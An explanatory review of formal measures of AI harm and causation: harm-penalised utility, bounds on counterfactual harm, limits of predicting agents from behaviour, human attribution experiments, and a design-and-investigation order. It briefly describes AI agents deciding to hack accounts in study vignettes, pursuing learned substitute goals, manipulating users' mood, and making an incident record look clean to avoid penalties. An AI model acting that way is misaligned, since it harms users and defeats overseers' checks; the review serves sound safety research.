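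Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes that trade, however large the penalty, because it prefers to shrink or cancel the investment. It treats market losses as though it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if its harm-aversion parameter, λ, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so a λ of 10, which sounds cautious, still exposes Alice to very large losses.

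Richens and colleagues prove that a score based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes can't reliably replace their measure, provided that users care enough about outcomes. They construct two worlds with identical outcome statistics and two equally useful actions, where the action that is more harmful in one world is less harmful in the other. Any such score ranks the actions the same way in both worlds, so an agent using it can cause needless harm in one of them.

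The same argument reveals a problem with their own method, because an agent can't tell from outcome data which world it is in. They suggest using an upper bound on harm when the full model is unknown. For a treatment with two possible outcomes, the harm can't exceed the share of patients who would recover untreated or the share who die under treatment, whichever is smaller. In the medical example, this gives 0.2 for both treatments, even though Treatment 1 harms nobody in the full model. Each treatment then scores 0.8 − 0.2λ, against 0.5 for no treatment, so an agent with λ above 1.5 would withhold both. The bound keeps the agent from accepting too much harm, but the agent may also withhold a safe drug.

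*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) raises another objection, that ranking treatments by counterfactual harm can produce a circle. An invented example has three equally common types of patient, with higher numbers meaning better health:

| Patient type | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Switching from drug A to drug B makes only a third of patients worse off, as does switching from B to C or from C back to A. A doctor who always preferred the switch that harmed fewer people would never settle on a drug. Harm-penalised utility avoids this cycle by comparing every drug with one fixed default. But all three drugs have the same average outcome, so whichever one the designer makes the default has zero harm and scores highest.

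The paper recommends an "interventionist" measure of harm, which uses only averages that an experiment can establish. This makes the measure much easier to estimate, but it also means the measure can't distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2 without further information about the patients. Making that distinction was the reason for measuring counterfactual harm.

For agents that act repeatedly, Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting the harm at each step, with a standard treatment plan as the default. Their formula gives extra weight only to losses within the same step. If Monday's treatment lowers a patient's wellbeing on Wednesday, the loss reduces the expected reward but doesn't count as harm, because Wednesday's comparison starts from the patient's condition on Wednesday. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also accounts for harm in sequential decisions. For an action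 that is better than another on average, it measures the share of people the action leaves worse off and the size of their loss.

Richens and colleagues mention that a company could also subtract expected harm from a path-specific score. In the side-effect case, a large enough λ would make the recommender show calm readers the balanced article. But like any penalty on side effects, it would bring back an incentive to control mood, and the company would have to decide how much harm to assign to anger. Assigning such values is reasonable for injuries or lost money, which courts and insurers already give monetary values. It is much less suitable for political views, where designers chose a path-specific objective because they didn't want to say which views were better.

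### Predicting harm from behaviour

Instead of using a causal model, a company might try watching the agent for long enough to predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what an observer could learn this way. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where it was observed.

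In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. A hospital wants to use it for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit all the earlier data equally well. In one, the first treatment would help 20% of the new patients and the second would help 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

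Sometimes the data rule out a decision, especially if the new circumstances were common during training. Experiments in several environments can narrow the possibilities further. But if the observer knows only that something will change, not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues also ask how much harm the AI itself expects a decision to cause. Let *p* be the decision's success rate and *p*₀ the default's. By their definition of harm, the answer lies between

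max{0, p₀ − p} and min{p₀, 1 − p}.

If the default succeeds 90% of the time and the decision 30%, the expected harm is between 0.6 and 0.7. The formula printed in the paper differs and appears to be wrong, since it would assign harm to a default action compared with itself whenever that action succeeded more than half the time. The corrected upper limit matches the bound from Richens and colleagues.

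These limits apply to the environment where people observed the agent, and they assume the observer knows what the agent is maximising. If the agent has learned a substitute goal, the observer has to assume how closely that goal tracks the intended one, and the predictions become less precise. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in new conditions, and a company has more reason to keep investigating after release.

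### How people assign causation

Juries and the public will also judge these incidents, and they don't use structural equations. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which someone lost money because a human or an AI hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss.

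| Story | Human's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI sets the goal and decides to hack | 48 | 78 |
| AI tells the human to hack accounts | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

The but-for test doesn't explain these ratings. When the human told the AI to hack, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the human as without the AI, yet they rated the human 20 points higher as a cause. Halpern's definition would count both as causes if the loss depended on each of them. Direct harm, which ignores effects that pass through someone else's decision, fits the ratings better. It attributes all the harm to whoever did the hacking, and participants rated that party higher in every story except the one where a human ordered an AI to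 hack. But it ignores the party who gave the instruction, to whom participants gave considerable weight.

The idea behind path-specific objectives comes closer to matching participants' ratings. In stories where only one party chose hacking as a way to get money, participants rated that party higher. When both parties chose it, participants rated the human higher, whichever role the human played. Neither formal method would distinguish the two parties in this way. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions.

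The ratings also depended on how the story described the AI. When it split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the rating for the user who had only asked for money fell from 51 to 25, although the user's actions were the same. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's rating but left the AI's largely unchanged. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI.

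These were invented stories about an obvious crime, so people might judge a recommender differently. Carro and Lagnado aimed to describe common-sense judgments, which influence legal decisions, not to decide which judgments are right. A company should expect a court to rank the parties differently than the company's own software does. The company's investigators should report who made a difference, who had which duties and who intended what as separate findings, so that a court can weigh them.

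### A working order

A company that wants both methods could combine them in this order:

1. Before training, write down the delicate states, the default, the agent's duties and the harms that matter. People with no stake in the company's revenue should help choose them.
2. Train with a path-specific objective for states that nobody should put a price on. Add a harm penalty only for losses that people can price.
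3. Test for side effects. If a serious one remains, remove the action that causes it or accept a penalty and the incentive that comes with it.
4. Before release, set up a record that the agent can't alter, and keep the verdicts out of its reward.
5. After an incident, establish whether the agent made a difference, then whether the harm was a means or a side effect. If it was a means, look for a missing arrow in the diagram or a learned goal that differs from the objective. If it was a side effect, return to the third step.
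6. Let people decide what to change, and check the new version against the investigations that the company set aside.

Companies will often lack something this order requires, such as a simulator. Without one, a designer can hold the delicate state at its current value or train one step at a time with an overseer's approval. Either may reduce performance, but that is worth accepting if the harm would be irreversible. If the harms are small, visible and easy to repair, the company can rely more on checks, since investigating one incident may take only an interview and a log. Without a simulator, though, investigators can't replay the incident, so they should report a range of possible harm instead of a single figure.

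Design has an advantage over checking when there is no trusted default. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to use the harmful route even with a poor default, as long as the filled-in value doesn't depend on the agent's action. Measuring harm is more sensitive to the default, because changing it can turn a harm into a benefit. Investigators can still ask whether the action was a cause of the outcome, which requires only a list of alternatives, and then report the harm under each default that the parties propose.

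If the record is unreliable, a series of clean verdicts is weak evidence that the agent is behaving well, and a penalty based on those verdicts would teach the agent to make the record look clean. The company then has to rely on the design and on limiting the agent to actions whose effects people can see directly. If it also lacks a simulator and a default that people trust, the safer choice is to give the agent less to do.
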